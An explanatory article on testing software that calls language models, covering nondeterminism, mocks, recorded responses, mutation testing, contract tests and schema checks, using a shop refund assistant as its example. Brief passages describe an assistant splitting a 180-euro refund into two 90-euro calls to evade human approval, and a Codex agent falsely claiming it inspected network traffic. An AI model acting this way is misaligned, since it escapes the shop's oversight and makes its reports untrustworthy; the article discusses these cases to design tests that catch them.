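# Testing software that calls language models: practices, evidence and limits

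## What is under test and why exact assertions fail

Many programs now use a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text that continues a given text piece by piece, for part of their work. The program sends the model an instruction and acts on the text it gets back, for example by filing a complaint, answering a customer or editing code. Testing such a program means running it on chosen inputs and deciding whether its behavior was acceptable. For conventional software, developers mostly do this with assertions, lines in a test that compare an actual result with an expected one and report a failure if they differ. They rerun the tests after every change so that they can find newly broken features before users do. This assumes that the same program returns the same output for the same input. A language model can return different outputs for the same input, and the company that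 serves the model can also replace it while the program around it stays the same.

### A support assistant

For example, an online shop might use an assistant to handle customer messages. The assistant must give each message one of three labels: refund, technical or other. It may also issue refunds by calling `issue_refund(order_id, amount)`, but the shop requires a person to approve any refund above 100 euros.

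A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the 38 euros back. The program looks up the order, combines the message, the order record and the shop's refund policy into one prompt, and sends it to the model. A request like this, whose reply the program uses, is a *model call*. The reply contains a label, a proposed function call and a sentence or two for the customer. Ordinary code then parses the reply, checks that the order exists, compares the amount with 100 euros, and either pays the refund or queues the case for staff.

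The *harness* is the ordinary code around the model: prompts, parser, tools, memory and control flow. In *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) divide it into two layers around the model. The outer layer holds interfaces, parsing, retries and tool code, and the middle layer assembles the prompt and manages the conversation. They find that conventional tests work unchanged on the outer layer and need reinterpretation in the middle layer, while the model itself needs probabilistic methods instead. The 100-euro check belongs to the outer layer, so a developer can feed it 100.00 and 100.01 and see which one reaches the queue without calling the model. Reading the code can't show whether the model will recognise the cracked kettle as a refund case.

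Ma and colleagues point out that faults also spread from one layer to another. If the order lookup drops a decimal point and writes 3800 into the prompt, the model may well propose a refund of 3,800 euros. The model then appears to be at fault, although the bug is in the harness.

### What happens to assertEqual

A developer used to conventional software might write this test:

```python
reply = assistant.answer("My kettle arrived cracked. I'd like my money back.")
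self.assertEqual(reply.text, "Sorry about the kettle. We have refunded 38 euros.")
```

A test that expects an exact reply may pass on Monday and fail on Tuesday because the model writes "I'm sorry to hear that! Your refund of 38 euros is on its way", even though the assistant did its job. The same assertion can also pass when it should fail, because it checks only the wording. The reply may match exactly even though the program has refunded the wrong order.

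The natural fix is to compare only the label, which helps a good deal. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) compared repeated model runs under settings that should have removed all randomness. It found that the answers a parser extracted were far more stable than the raw text, but still showed instability of up to 15%. A test on the label will therefore have fewer spurious failures, but it will still have some, and which messages trigger them depends on the causes of the instability.

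### Where the variation comes from

The most familiar cause is sampling. A model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σⱼ exp(z(j) / T)

The server then draws the next token at random from these probabilities. The temperature, T, flattens the probabilities when it is high and concentrates them on the most likely token when it is low. By convention, a temperature of 0 means always taking the token with the highest score. If "refund" has a probability of 0.9 when the model writes the label, about one run in ten will give the kettle some other label.

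The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a fixed starting value, or seed, should repeat them. But developers who use a hosted model have limited control over its randomness. OpenAI promises only a best effort in its guide to the seed parameter, and Microsoft warns that replies can vary even when the seed and the identifier of the server configuration both match. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a developer sets a non-default temperature on Claude Opus 4.7 or 4.8, and *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 has no temperature setting. That study ran GPT-5 three times on one task, writing test cases for 43 requirements. The overall success rate stayed close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases stayed the same for only 33 of the 43 requirements.

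Even at temperature 0, the same prompt can produce different replies. Floating-point numbers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of additions affects the result: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A model's scores come from very long sums. The programs that compute them on a graphics processor, called kernels, split each sum into parts, and the split depends on how many requests the server is processing together. Servers batch requests from different customers to save time, so the batch size varies with traffic. Other customers' traffic therefore changes the order of addition, which changes the last digits of the scores. When two tokens are nearly tied, that can change which one the model writes, and the rest of the reply depends on that token.

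Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, identified batch size as the main cause of nondeterminism. Repeating the same matrix multiplication a thousand times on the same data gave the same bits every time, which contradicted the usual explanation that outputs vary because processor cores finish their work in an unpredictable order. But multiplying one row alone gave a different result for that row than multiplying it as part of a larger matrix. A computation is *batch-invariant* if the result for one request does not depend on what else is in the batch, and standard kernels lack this property.

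The lab then asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" a thousand times at temperature 0, with replies of 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All thousand replies were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they diverged: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the lab used batch-invariant kernels, all thousand replies were identical.

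Such flips are rare at any one step. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that batching changed a small model's top token at 62 of 32,640 steps, and that the two leading scores were within 0.05 of each other every time. But a long reply has many steps, and one flip is enough to change the reply. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, compared replies generated alone with replies generated under load. Hundreds of tokens usually matched before the first difference, and almost none matched after it.

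This suggests that the support assistant will have the most trouble with ambiguous messages. "Refund my broken kettle" leaves little doubt about the label, but "Your app charged me twice and now it won't open" could be either refund or technical, so a change in the last digits can change the label.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave the same model 1,319 school mathematics problems under three levels of server load. The text of the response changed on 790 problems and the final answer changed on 33, while overall accuracy moved by 0.3 percentage points. An exact comparison of the text would have flagged more than half of the problems, and a comparison of final answers about 2.5% of them. Comparing overall accuracy would have shown almost no change.

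Two further findings should make developers wary of a quick check at temperature 0. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that, for one model on one type of processor, batching had no effect on inputs of 512 tokens but changed the scores at more than half of the steps on inputs of 384 tokens in batches of 8 or 16. A developer who tested only the longer inputs would have concluded that the model was deterministic. The arithmetic also matters when sampling is switched on. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured clear shifts in token probabilities that were between 0.1 and 0.9, and much smaller shifts in those near 0 and 1.

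The remaining variation comes from outside the model. Hydari and Iqbal (2026) trace it through the agent's loop in *The Token Not Taken*, which also uses a refund agent as its example. The program builds a context, the model writes an output, and the parser turns that output into an action. The action returns an observation, which enters the next context. Each stage can differ between runs. A search may retrieve a different paragraph of the refund policy. An order may change from "in transit" to "delivered" between two tests, or the return deadline may pass. A lookup may time out and trigger the program's fallback. As Hydari and Iqbal put it, a seed cannot keep a database row fixed. Two test runs that look alike to the developer may therefore have sent the model different prompts.

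### Removing the variation or measuring it

Engineers can remove the numerical part of the variation if they run the model themselves, but doing so slows the model down. On a simple benchmark that took 26 seconds with default settings, Thinking Machines Lab's first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and 42 after the lab improved one kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source model server, built on the lab's kernels. Gond and colleagues measured how much that mode reduces output. With eleven requests running, the server produced 931 tokens a second. When one of the eleven needed a deterministic reply, all of them had to use the slower kernels, and output fell by 56%, to 415. On larger offline workloads the loss was between 24% and 36%.

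LLM-42, their alternative, keeps the fast kernels and checks the output. The server generates a stretch of tokens as usual, then replays it in a pass of fixed size, in which the additions always happen in the same order. It keeps the tokens up to the first mismatch, takes the next token from the replay, discards the rest and resumes from there. Only requests that carry a flag go through this check, so a team could turn it on in tests and leave it off in production. In the one-in-eleven case, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens a second. In the prototype, each check briefly paused all the other requests on the server.

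The slowdown from deterministic serving has kept shrinking. Detent keeps the fast kernels but stops the server from switching between them according to the batch. It took 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM. *CoRun* (2026) controls the shape of the batches instead and reports 15% to 324% more throughput than batch-invariant serving.

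A mode labelled "deterministic" still needs checking on the model being used. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang, varying the batch, the way the server divided the prompt and its reuse of earlier work. Three of the four gave matching results in every comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, but all four produced mismatches of every type on Gemma 3 4B. Customers who rent a model over the internet cannot choose the kernels.

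Researchers disagree about whether determinism is worth the effort. Thinking Machines Lab thinks it is, and regards the habit of dismissing small numerical differences as "defeatism" that hides real bugs. Gond and colleagues want determinism for selected work, including regression testing. Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) disagree in *Stochastic CHAOS*. They argue that a language model defines a distribution over replies, and that a test that checks one canonical reply per prompt misses most of it. Such a test makes models look more reliable on reworded prompts than they are, and overlooks rare harmful replies that appear only over many samples. They would prioritize stable frequencies of outcomes (distributional reproducibility) and stable meaning (semantic stability) over bit-for-bit identical output.

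The two camps disagree less than their titles suggest, since Joshi and colleagues grant that bitwise-identical outputs are extremely valuable for debugging and regression testing. Suppose the assistant once refunded 380 euros for the 38-euro kettle. A developer who can replay that run exactly has a good chance of finding out why, but can't tell from the replay how often the error happens. If it occurs in one run out of 200 under sampling, a deterministic test will show it either every time or never, and both results misrepresent its frequency. Developers can use reproducible runs to diagnose a known failure and repeated runs under production settings to judge whether the assistant is good enough to ship.

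Neither kind of run makes a model update safe. Qin and colleagues define determinism for a fixed configuration, which includes the model weights, and add that a deterministic system may still give wrong outputs. If an old model labels the kettle "refund" on every run and a new one labels it "technical" on every run, both are reproducible. Exact comparison is also of little use here, because a new model will phrase nearly everything differently and the test will fail whether the assistant has got worse, got better or stayed the same.

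### Three kinds of change

What a developer can learn from a failing test depends partly on what has changed.

In a chosen model swap, the developer moves the assistant to another model, perhaps because it is cheaper or more capable. The developer knows the date of the change and can usually still compare the new model with the old one. Sometimes, though, the developer has to switch. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page says that the company regularly retires older models and that applications may need occasional updates to keep working.

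A silent provider change is one made behind an unchanged model name. Joshi and colleagues note that a provider may substitute a new version or a fine-tuned variant without announcing it. The change can also be smaller. OpenAI's seed guide says that the company may alter the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year, and offers an identifier, the system fingerprint, for tracking such changes. If a silent change causes the shop's refunds to go wrong, the shop will find no matching change in its own code history, and the provider's old version may be gone before anyone looks.

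The third possibility is a change to the prompt or harness. A developer might shorten the refund policy in the prompt, add a tool or tighten the parser. Version control records the edit, and the developer can undo it. Although the model is the same, the assistant may behave quite differently, because a small change of wording in the prompt can shift the output. If a team swaps the model and rewrites the prompt in one release, either change could have caused a drop in quality.

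### Regression, misalignment and the oracle

A *behavioural regression* is a fall, after any of these changes, in how often the program does what it is required to do. A single run is weak evidence of how often that happens, so regression is defined by the *pass rate*, the probability p that a run of a given test case is acceptable. If k of n runs are acceptable, k/n estimates p. The kettle case has regressed if p is lower after the change. A drop from 96 acceptable runs in 100 to 94 may be chance, and working out how many runs are needed to tell requires statistics.

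*Misalignment* is behaviour that goes against what developers or users intend, and it can occur even when the task succeeds. For example, an assistant might correctly label a message from a customer who is owed 180 euros, then call `issue_refund` twice, for 90 euros each. Because neither call exceeds 100 euros, the harness pays both without a person's approval. The customer is content, and the pass rate for labels does not change. A regression can also occur without misalignment, as when a new model puts a stray comma in its structured output and the parser rejects it.

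Both definitions depend on the word "acceptable", so a test needs a way to decide which outputs are acceptable. Software testers call whatever makes that decision the *oracle*. It can be a rule, a reference answer, a person, or another language model acting as a grader. In conventional testing, the oracle is often the expected value in the assertion. For programs that act through a model, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026), in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, describe correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued". Many different replies may be right, and which ones are right can depend on the user and the context. The oracle problem here is how to write an assertion that accepts those replies and still catches real faults.

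Some of the assistant's outputs are easier to check than others. A rule can check whether a refund goes to the right order. The label for a clear message can be compared with one reference answer, but two experienced support workers might disagree about how to label the message from the customer whom the app charged twice. Checking whether the reply is polite and accurate takes judgement. Ma and colleagues list substitutes for exact comparison, such as a grader or a score for how similar the reply is to a reference text. Someone has to choose the threshold for the score, and someone has to check the grader for bias and inconsistency.

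A failed run is also harder to interpret than a failed unit test. According to Huo and colleagues, the cause can be a real defect, chance in sampling, a condition in the environment, or some mixture of these. They add that many failures are visible only in the *trajectory*, the record of reasoning steps, tool calls and results that led to the final output. For example, the assistant may tell a customer that the money is on its way without calling `issue_refund`, and an oracle that checks only the reply would pass that run. An oracle that checks each call separately would also pass the two 90-euro refunds. To reject them, it must add up the refunds for each order.

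## Tests that replace the model with fixed responses

A developer can check the harness without this variation by replacing the model with a *mock*, which returns a fixed response. The mock has the same interface as the real model client, so the rest of the program runs unchanged. The test takes a fraction of a second and uses no paid tokens, and its result doesn't depend on sampling or server load.

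For the support assistant, a test of the 100-euro rule might look like this:

```python
class FixedModel:
    def __init__(self, reply):
        self.reply = reply
        self.prompts = []

    def complete(self, prompt):
        self.prompts.append(prompt)
        return self.reply

def test_large_refund_waits_for_approval():
    model = FixedModel("""{"label": "refund",
                           "call": {"order_id": "A17", "amount": 150},
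                           "message": "Your refund is on its way."}""")
    shop = FakeShop(orders={"A17": 150})

    Assistant(model, shop).answer("My coffee machine arrived broken.")

    assert shop.payments == []
    assert shop.approval_queue == [("A17", 150)]
```

`FixedModel` returns the same text for every prompt and keeps a list of the prompts it received. `FakeShop` stands in for the order database and the payment system, so the test doesn't pay out real money. The assertions check that the assistant made no payment and put one case in the queue for staff.

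The fixed reply also contains a sentence that isn't true yet, because no money is on its way until someone approves the refund. Another assertion could check that the harness holds this sentence back. With a live model, the developer would have to wait for the model to write a similar sentence before testing this.

### Malformed replies and missing fields

The developer can edit the reply to test situations that a live model produces only occasionally. For example, the model might reach its length limit and the reply break off after `"amount": 15`, before the final zero of 150. A strict parser rejects the text, and the harness should then pass the message to staff. A lenient parser that repairs incomplete JSON would read the amount as 15 euros, and the harness would pay it without approval because it is below the approval limit.

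If the reply has no amount, comparing the missing value with 100 raises an exception in Python, and the customer gets no answer unless the harness catches it. In JavaScript, the comparison gives `false`, so a harness that queues only amounts above 100 would go on to the payment step.

Real harnesses break in similar ways. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,037 bug reports from two coding agents, Codex and Gemini-CLI, and two frameworks for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. In 255 of them, the bug depended on a particular kind of model reply. In one LangChain report, the model wrote "Assistant, how can I help you today?" where the parser expected markers such as "Action:", and the program stopped with an error. In a CrewAI report, the model's request to a coworker left out the coworker's name, and the user received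 a raw Python error about a missing value.

The same kind of reply can cause different failures in different harnesses. In LangChain, 11 of the 12 reports about unexpected tool arguments described a crash. Gemini-CLI often returns the error to the model for another attempt, and 13 of its 29 reports described a retry loop. In either case, a developer can copy the reply that caused the failure into a mock, fix the harness and keep the test to catch the fault if a later change brings it back.

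Silent errors, which give the user no crash or warning, are harder to test for. They were the largest group, with 108 of the 255 bugs. In one Codex report, the agent said it had opened a browser's developer tools and inspected the network traffic, although it had no access to those tools and the log showed no such calls. A mock can return a false claim like this on every run, but the test will fail only if an assertion compares the claim with the log.

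### Recording a real reply

A handwritten reply contains only what the developer expects the model to send. A *recorded response* is instead a real reply that the developer saves once and replays in later tests. VCR.py, a Python library, does this for any service that a program reaches over the web. On the first run, it lets the request through to the provider and saves the request and response in a file called a cassette. On later runs, it intercepts the request, looks for a match in the cassette and returns the saved response, which the harness parses as usual.

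By default, VCR.py treats two requests as a match if they have the same method and URL, according to its *Configuration* page. But a program typically sends all its model calls to one URL and puts the prompt in the request body, which the default doesn't compare. A developer could delete a refund policy from the prompt, and the test would still replay the old reply and pass.

The developer can tell the library to compare the body as well. Then even adding a comma to the prompt prevents a match. A prompt that contains today's date or a random case number will stop matching when that value changes, unless the test stores the value with the recording and reuses it. VCR.py's *Advanced Features* page describes a way to do this and lets developers write their own matching rule. For the shop, such a rule might compare the customer's message, the order record and the model name, and ignore the rest.

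The order of calls also matters because, by default, each saved response plays only once. If the assistant makes three calls to the same address, it receives the three saved responses in turn. A harness change that adds a call at the start shifts every response by one place, and the test may then fail for a reason that has little to do with the change.

The developer has to remove secrets from the cassette before it goes into version control. VCR.py can drop the header that carries the access key, or replace the key with a placeholder wherever it occurs. The replacement misses secrets inside a compressed response unless the developer turns on decompression, and the filter for named fields in a JSON body covers only top-level fields by default. None of these settings will detect a customer's name in the middle of a prompt, so recording with invented customers is safer.

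A record mode determines what happens when no recording matches. In its usual mode, VCR.py replays the responses it has and records new ones if there is no cassette yet; if a cassette exists, any new request raises an error, according to the library's description on PyPI, the Python package index. rOpenSci's *Record modes*, written for a similar library in R, describes a stricter mode that never sends a new request and another that always records and never replays, which developers can use to refresh old responses.

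Developers can easily put off refreshing recordings. VCR.py can rewrite the saved requests when it loads a cassette, so old recordings still match after an address changes. This saves work if nothing else has changed. If a developer uses the same feature to replace the old model's name with the new one, the tests will use the old model's replies as if they came from the new model.

### Why these tests miss a model update

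Let *x* be the customer's message and *h* the harness. In production, the assistant's behaviour is

h(x, M(prompt)),

where M is the live model. A test with a fixed reply *r* runs h(x, r) instead. If the provider replaces M with a new model, h, x and r all stay the same, so the test gives the same result as before. Adding more such tests doesn't help, since the live model has no part in any of them.

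If the model labels the cracked kettle "technical" after an update, the shop's customers will notice, but every replayed test will still pass. The tests will also pass if the new model picks the right label but wraps its JSON in a code block that the parser can't read. A mock could have exposed this fault in the harness, but only if someone had anticipated that format. The LangChain crash happened in much the same way, when a user connected a model that didn't write the markers the parser expected.

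These tests also miss problems caused by prompt changes, because the mock returns the same reply whatever the prompt contains. A test can still inspect what the harness sent. In the example above, checking `model.prompts` would reveal the lookup bug that turns 38 euros into 3800, but not whether a reworded refund policy leads the model to worse decisions. Huo and colleagues want stand-ins for tools that also simulate how a tool's description affects the agent's reasoning, which fixed replies cannot do.

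Fixed replies are of limited use against misalignment. To test the safeguard, a mock can propose the pair of 90-euro refunds that together evade the limit, and the test can check that the harness stops the second. Measuring how often a new model would attempt the split requires running the live model.

### What developers test

Hasan, Li and colleagues collected tests from 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications, and classified a random sample of 759 by hand (*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks*, 2025). Mocks and other stand-ins appeared in 23.9% of the framework tests and 20.5% of the application tests. About 30% of the framework tests and 39% of the application tests targeted tools, parsers and similar components. In each group, about 5% targeted the model and about 1% targeted prompts.

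One of their examples shows how little a mocked test may check. It replaces a web request with a saved file that contains an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text. The assertions check only that the embedding exists and contains at least one number, so almost any saved embedding would pass.

Hasan and colleagues consider the neglect of prompts dangerous, because an update to a hosted model can break a prompt that used to work. Their count may somewhat overstate the neglect, because they looked only at Python functions that follow the usual naming convention for tests. A team that checks its prompts with a separate script or a commercial service would appear not to check them.

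Smaller studies with different designs had similar findings. *Testing the Untestable* (Magalhaes, Santos and colleagues, 2025) analysed 99 reports by students from 21 project teams and found that most testing was manual exploration, though some teams wrote unit tests for parsers and backend code. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and Shin, 2026) examined 157 open-source agent projects and found that quality assurance mostly consisted of validating basic functions and restricting high-risk actions. *Tangent* (Rangeet Pan and colleagues, 2026), a study of agent applications, also found that developers rely heavily on mocks.

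### How much of the harness the tests check

Mocks can test only the harness. In *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (October 2026), Xiong, Ge and colleagues measured how well they do so in ten widely used open-source agents. They concentrated on *model-dependent* code, meaning every harness statement whose data or execution depends on a model's output. In the support assistant, the comparison with 100 euros is model-dependent, but the code that opens the database connection is not.

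To find this code, they built a program that starts at each model call and follows the reply through assignments, fields, function arguments and return values. It also includes statements that run only if a condition on the reply holds. It repeats these steps until it finds no more dependent statements. On average, model-dependent code made up 22% of an agent's lines but 32% of its branches, the alternative paths a program can take at a decision.

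Coverage is the share of lines or branches that the tests run. *Mutation testing* measures whether the tests would notice a fault in that code, which coverage doesn't show. A tool makes many copies of the program, called mutants, puts one small fault in each, and runs the tests on them. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program but fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill.

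For example, a tool might change `amount > 100` to `amount >= 100`. The test with a refund of 150 euros runs this line but passes on both versions, so the mutant survives. A test with a refund of exactly 100 euros kills it, because the original pays at once and the mutant sends the case to staff.

| Agent | Line coverage of model-dependent code | Branch coverage of model-dependent code | Mutation score |
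|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi Code | 93% | 83% | 70.9% |
| Roo Code | 68% | 62% | 60.9% |
| OpenClaw | 57% | 51% | 53.2% |
| OpenHands | 55% | 53% | 41.7% |
| Aider | 54% | 49% | 35.1% |
| Browser Use | 28% | 25% | 25.2% |
| SWE-agent | 45% | 44% | 24.1% |
| PR-Agent | 27% | 26% | 16.9% |
| GPT Researcher | 11% | 11% | 4.5% |
| RD-Agent | 5% | 7% | 3.6% |
| Mean | 44% | 41% | 33.6% |

On average, the tests missed about two thirds of the artificial faults, or mutants. About 38% of all mutants were in code that no test ran, and about 26% ran without causing any test to fail. Tests that cover more code do not necessarily detect more faults. SWE-agent's tests run far more of the model-dependent lines than Browser Use's do, but the two agents have almost the same mutation score.

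Xiong and colleagues also examined 700 conditions in model-dependent code, such as whether a reply contains a tool call. Existing tests tried every outcome for only 26% of these conditions, and half were never reached by any test. Rules that allow or forbid an action, like the shop's 100-euro limit, had the highest share fully tested, at 50%. Error recovery, which includes handling a truncated reply, was among the least tested at 18%, and the figure for code that coordinates an agent's steps was 14%.

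All ten agents use mocks extensively, so mocking alone doesn't explain why some score so much higher. Xiong and colleagues compared Kimi Code with OpenClaw, whose score is above average but well below Kimi Code's. Kimi Code has reusable helpers that build complete model replies, play out valid sequences of messages and run small local servers in place of the provider, so a developer can change one detail and leave the rest valid. OpenClaw's developers often have to build mocks from scratch for each test, so reaching unusual paths takes a lot of work.

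This explanation is plausible, though it comes from reading the code of two projects. OpenClaw also has about five times as many lines of code as Kimi Code, which could account for some of the difference.

### Generating better mocks

The same researchers built a tool, HarnessTester, based on this observation. It picks model-dependent code that no test reaches and has a language model write a test for it. The tool instructs the model to keep mocked replies and program state realistic, and lets it look up the definition of any class or function it needs for a mock. Xiong and colleagues call the underlying requirements agent-harness contracts.

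HarnessTester raised line coverage of model-dependent code by an average of 26 percentage points in two hours per project. It also improved the mutation score more than the competing tools did on all ten agents, although the improvement on OpenClaw was only 0.39 points, with 185 more of the 46,967 mutants killed.

Artificial faults may differ from real ones, so the researchers also collected 250 bugs that the agents' developers had already fixed and that no existing test had exposed. They gave each tool the bug's location but no description. A bug counted as found only if a test failed on the faulty version and passed on the fixed one, and a person then confirmed that the test had exposed the same bug. HarnessTester found 43 bugs, while the best general-purpose tools found two. Without its support for realistic mocks, HarnessTester found 15.

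This is a large improvement, but HarnessTester missed 207 bugs even when given their locations. It also produced seven false detections, some caused by unrealistic mocks. One test left a required field out of a tool call and expected the program to fall back on undocumented behaviour.

HarnessTester found 122 bugs when run on 100 functions from each agent's latest codebase, and 88 of the bugs were new. Developers had confirmed 69 of the new ones by publication. One was in Browser Use, which removes passwords and keys from an agent's history before saving it. Browser Use missed secrets in a list inside another list, so a tool call with nested data left a key readable in the saved file. An ordinary reply from any model could trigger this leak, and finding it didn't require a live model.

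### The case for recordings

In *Testing GenAI Applications*, the engineer Adrian Cole draws on his work on an open-source gateway that passes model calls to different providers to argue for testing with recorded responses. Because a recorded test is based on a request that was once live, he places it somewhere between a unit test and an integration test. Recordings also preserve details that the documentation omits. When Cole tried GPT-5 nano, the responses contained fields that OpenAI hadn't documented for that use, and a developer writing a mock from the documentation would have left them out. He prefers recordings to the common habit of retrying failed tests, which doesn't fix the cause.

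He also warns that everything in the test has to be repeatable, and that a single library whose requests the recorder can't intercept will make the test unreliable again.

The main objection is that a recording shows how a past model replied on one occasion. When a service changes, Cole recommends deleting the recording's cassette file and recording again, which helps after a model update. For example, if the new model wraps its JSON in a code block, the parser will fail in the test before it fails for customers.

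But a new recording is still a single reply. If the pass rate for the kettle case has dropped from 0.95 to 0.80, the new recording has an 80% chance of passing, and if it does, the test will replay that reply until the next refresh. Developers can unintentionally make this worse by blaming a bad reply on chance and recording again until the test passes, which selects the model's better replies and discards the evidence of a regression.

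*Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (Kohl, Kruse and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, developed at BMW and Amazon Web Services, that combines fixed and live replies in one test. The program records every model call and tool call in a trace of each conversation turn. Mocks supply some or all of the model's replies. Assertions check the trace, so the wording of the final answer doesn't matter.

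One of their tests is for an assistant that helps drivers with their cars. Scripted replies take the conversation through a greeting and a check of the vehicle. The driver then asks for winter tyres, and the live model answers from there. The test passes if the trace shows that the assistant listed the available appointments and booked one with the right reason. With a fully live model, the developer might need several attempts to reach the tyre request.

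Kohl and colleagues test in layers: first single components, then the connections between them with a mocked model, and finally the complete system. A failure in one layer stops the run before the more expensive tests begin. They report faster diagnosis and earlier detection of faults, but they describe their evidence as qualitative and did not compare development with and without the method. They also warn that an integration test that mocks every component shows little about how the components work together.

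LangChain's documentation similarly distinguishes unit tests, which use in-memory stand-ins, from integration tests, which make real network calls, and notes that agent developers tend to rely more on integration tests. The winter-tyre test gets its last replies from the live model, so it can fail after a model update or even when nothing has changed.

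## Contract tests between the model and the code

A mock can keep returning old responses after the real service has changed. Developers of web services had this problem long before language models, and one of their solutions is *consumer-driven contract testing*. The service that sends a request is the consumer, and the service that answers it is the provider. The consumer's developers write down what they rely on, and the provider's developers check their service against that list before each release.

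Suppose the shop keeps its orders in a separate service. The support assistant requests order A17 and uses two fields from the response, `price_paid` and `status`. The assistant's developers write a test against a stand-in that returns those fields, and a tool such as Pact saves the request and the expected fields in a file, the *contract*. The order team's build sends the same request to the real order service and checks for those fields. If someone on the order team renames `price_paid`, that team's build fails before the change reaches the assistant. The team can still change any field that no consumer has listed. Because the same file defines the stand-in and the checks on the real service, the teams will notice if the two stop matching, as long as both run their tests.

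### Running both sides

A model provider documents its interface: where to send requests, how to format them, and often how to make replies fit a given format. It doesn't promise that the model will label a message about a cracked kettle "refund", and it doesn't run the shop's contract tests before changing the model. The shop therefore has to run both the provider's and its own side of the tests.

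On the harness side, developers use mocks to check that the harness handles the replies the contract allows and rejects the ones it forbids. They can also check the mocks against the contract, which exposes unrealistic replies like those behind some of HarnessTester's false detections. On the model side, the tests send real prompts to the live model and apply the same checks to its replies. Developers have to rerun these tests before switching models and also on a schedule, because a model can change without notice.

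This arrangement is weaker than contract testing between web services in two ways. There, a failed test stops the provider's release. The shop can stop only its own release, and if the provider changes the model silently, customers may already be using the new one when the test fails. The result is also a pass rate instead of a clear pass or fail, because the order service either returns `price_paid` or it doesn't, whereas a model may meet the contract on 98 runs out of 100.

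### The shape of a reply

The easiest thing to check is the shape of the reply. JSON Schema is a standard notation for this, and a schema for the assistant might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "label": {"enum": ["refund", "technical", "other"]},
    "call": {
      "type": ["object", "null"],
      "properties": {
        "order_id": {"type": "string"},
        "amount": {"type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0}
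      },
      "required": ["order_id", "amount"]
    },
    "message": {"type": "string"}
  },
  "required": ["label", "call", "message"]
}
```

This schema rejects a missing amount, an amount written as text, or a label that the shop doesn't use. Now suppose the customer with the cracked kettle paid 38 euros for order K52, and the model replies:

```json
{"label": "refund",
 "call": {"order_id": "K25", "amount": 83},
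 "message": "We have refunded 38 euros for your kettle."}
```

The model has swapped the digits in the order number and in the amount, and K25 is another customer's order. The reply still satisfies the schema and passes the 100-euro check.

Many model servers can enforce a schema while the model is writing, a technique called *constrained decoding*. At each step, the server works out the set V of tokens that could still lead to a valid reply, and gives every other token a probability of zero:

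p′(i) = p(i) / Σⱼ p(j) for i in V, with the sum over V, and p′(i) = 0 otherwise

The formula also shows why the technique does not correct values that are valid but wrong. After `"amount": `, the digits 3 and 8 are both in V, so the constraint leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged, and if the wrong digit was more likely before, it still is.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested constrained decoding with five small models on 14 tasks. Either of two constraint libraries made all replies fit the schema, compared with 78.6% to 100% without constraints, depending on the model. One library, XGrammar, took only 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a schema. Some content errors also disappeared. Two models that had written prices as text, such as "$4.98", wrote correct numbers when constrained.

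Other errors remained. One task called for a web search and an email. The smallest model produced only the search, with or without constraints, and the schema allowed this because a single call was enough to satisfy it. Another model produced both calls under XGrammar and got full marks from the automatic scorer, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

### Valid replies with wrong values

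Larger tests have found the same gap. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the reply with a reference answer. On 5,000 text records, GPT-5.4's replies fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but only 48.6% were right in every field. The best model got 83.0% of the individual values right, but on meeting transcripts the best result was 23.7%. In one case, a model returned "25 to 35" when the meeting had discussed customers aged 15 to 35.

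These scores somewhat understate the models' performance, because the benchmark counts "United States" as wrong when the reference answer is "American". The researchers work for the company that makes one of the ranked models.

Their results show how a schema test could mislead a team that changes models. GPT-5's output fitted the schema more often than the older GPT-4.1's (98.8% against 97.4%), so a schema test would have shown an improvement, but fewer of its values were exactly right (79.5% against 81.1%). Part of that drop is probably due to phrasing, because GPT-5 scored slightly higher on a measure that gives credit for overlapping words. New phrasing can still break code that compares strings exactly.

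When Singh and colleagues had the provider enforce the schema for three models on the transcripts, the share of correct values changed little, by between −0.7 and +3.3 percentage points. With enforcement, the share of GPT-5.4's replies that fitted the schema fell from 86.9% to 80.8%, so developers should keep checking replies against the schema even when the provider offers to enforce it.

Tool calls follow the same pattern. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) compared unconstrained replies with replies constrained by a schema on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which checks whether a model picks the expected function and arguments. The schema did not improve accuracy for the Llama and Mistral models, whose calls were already well formed. For Qwen3-8B, it raised the share of well-formed calls by 15.5 points and accuracy by 5.5 points.

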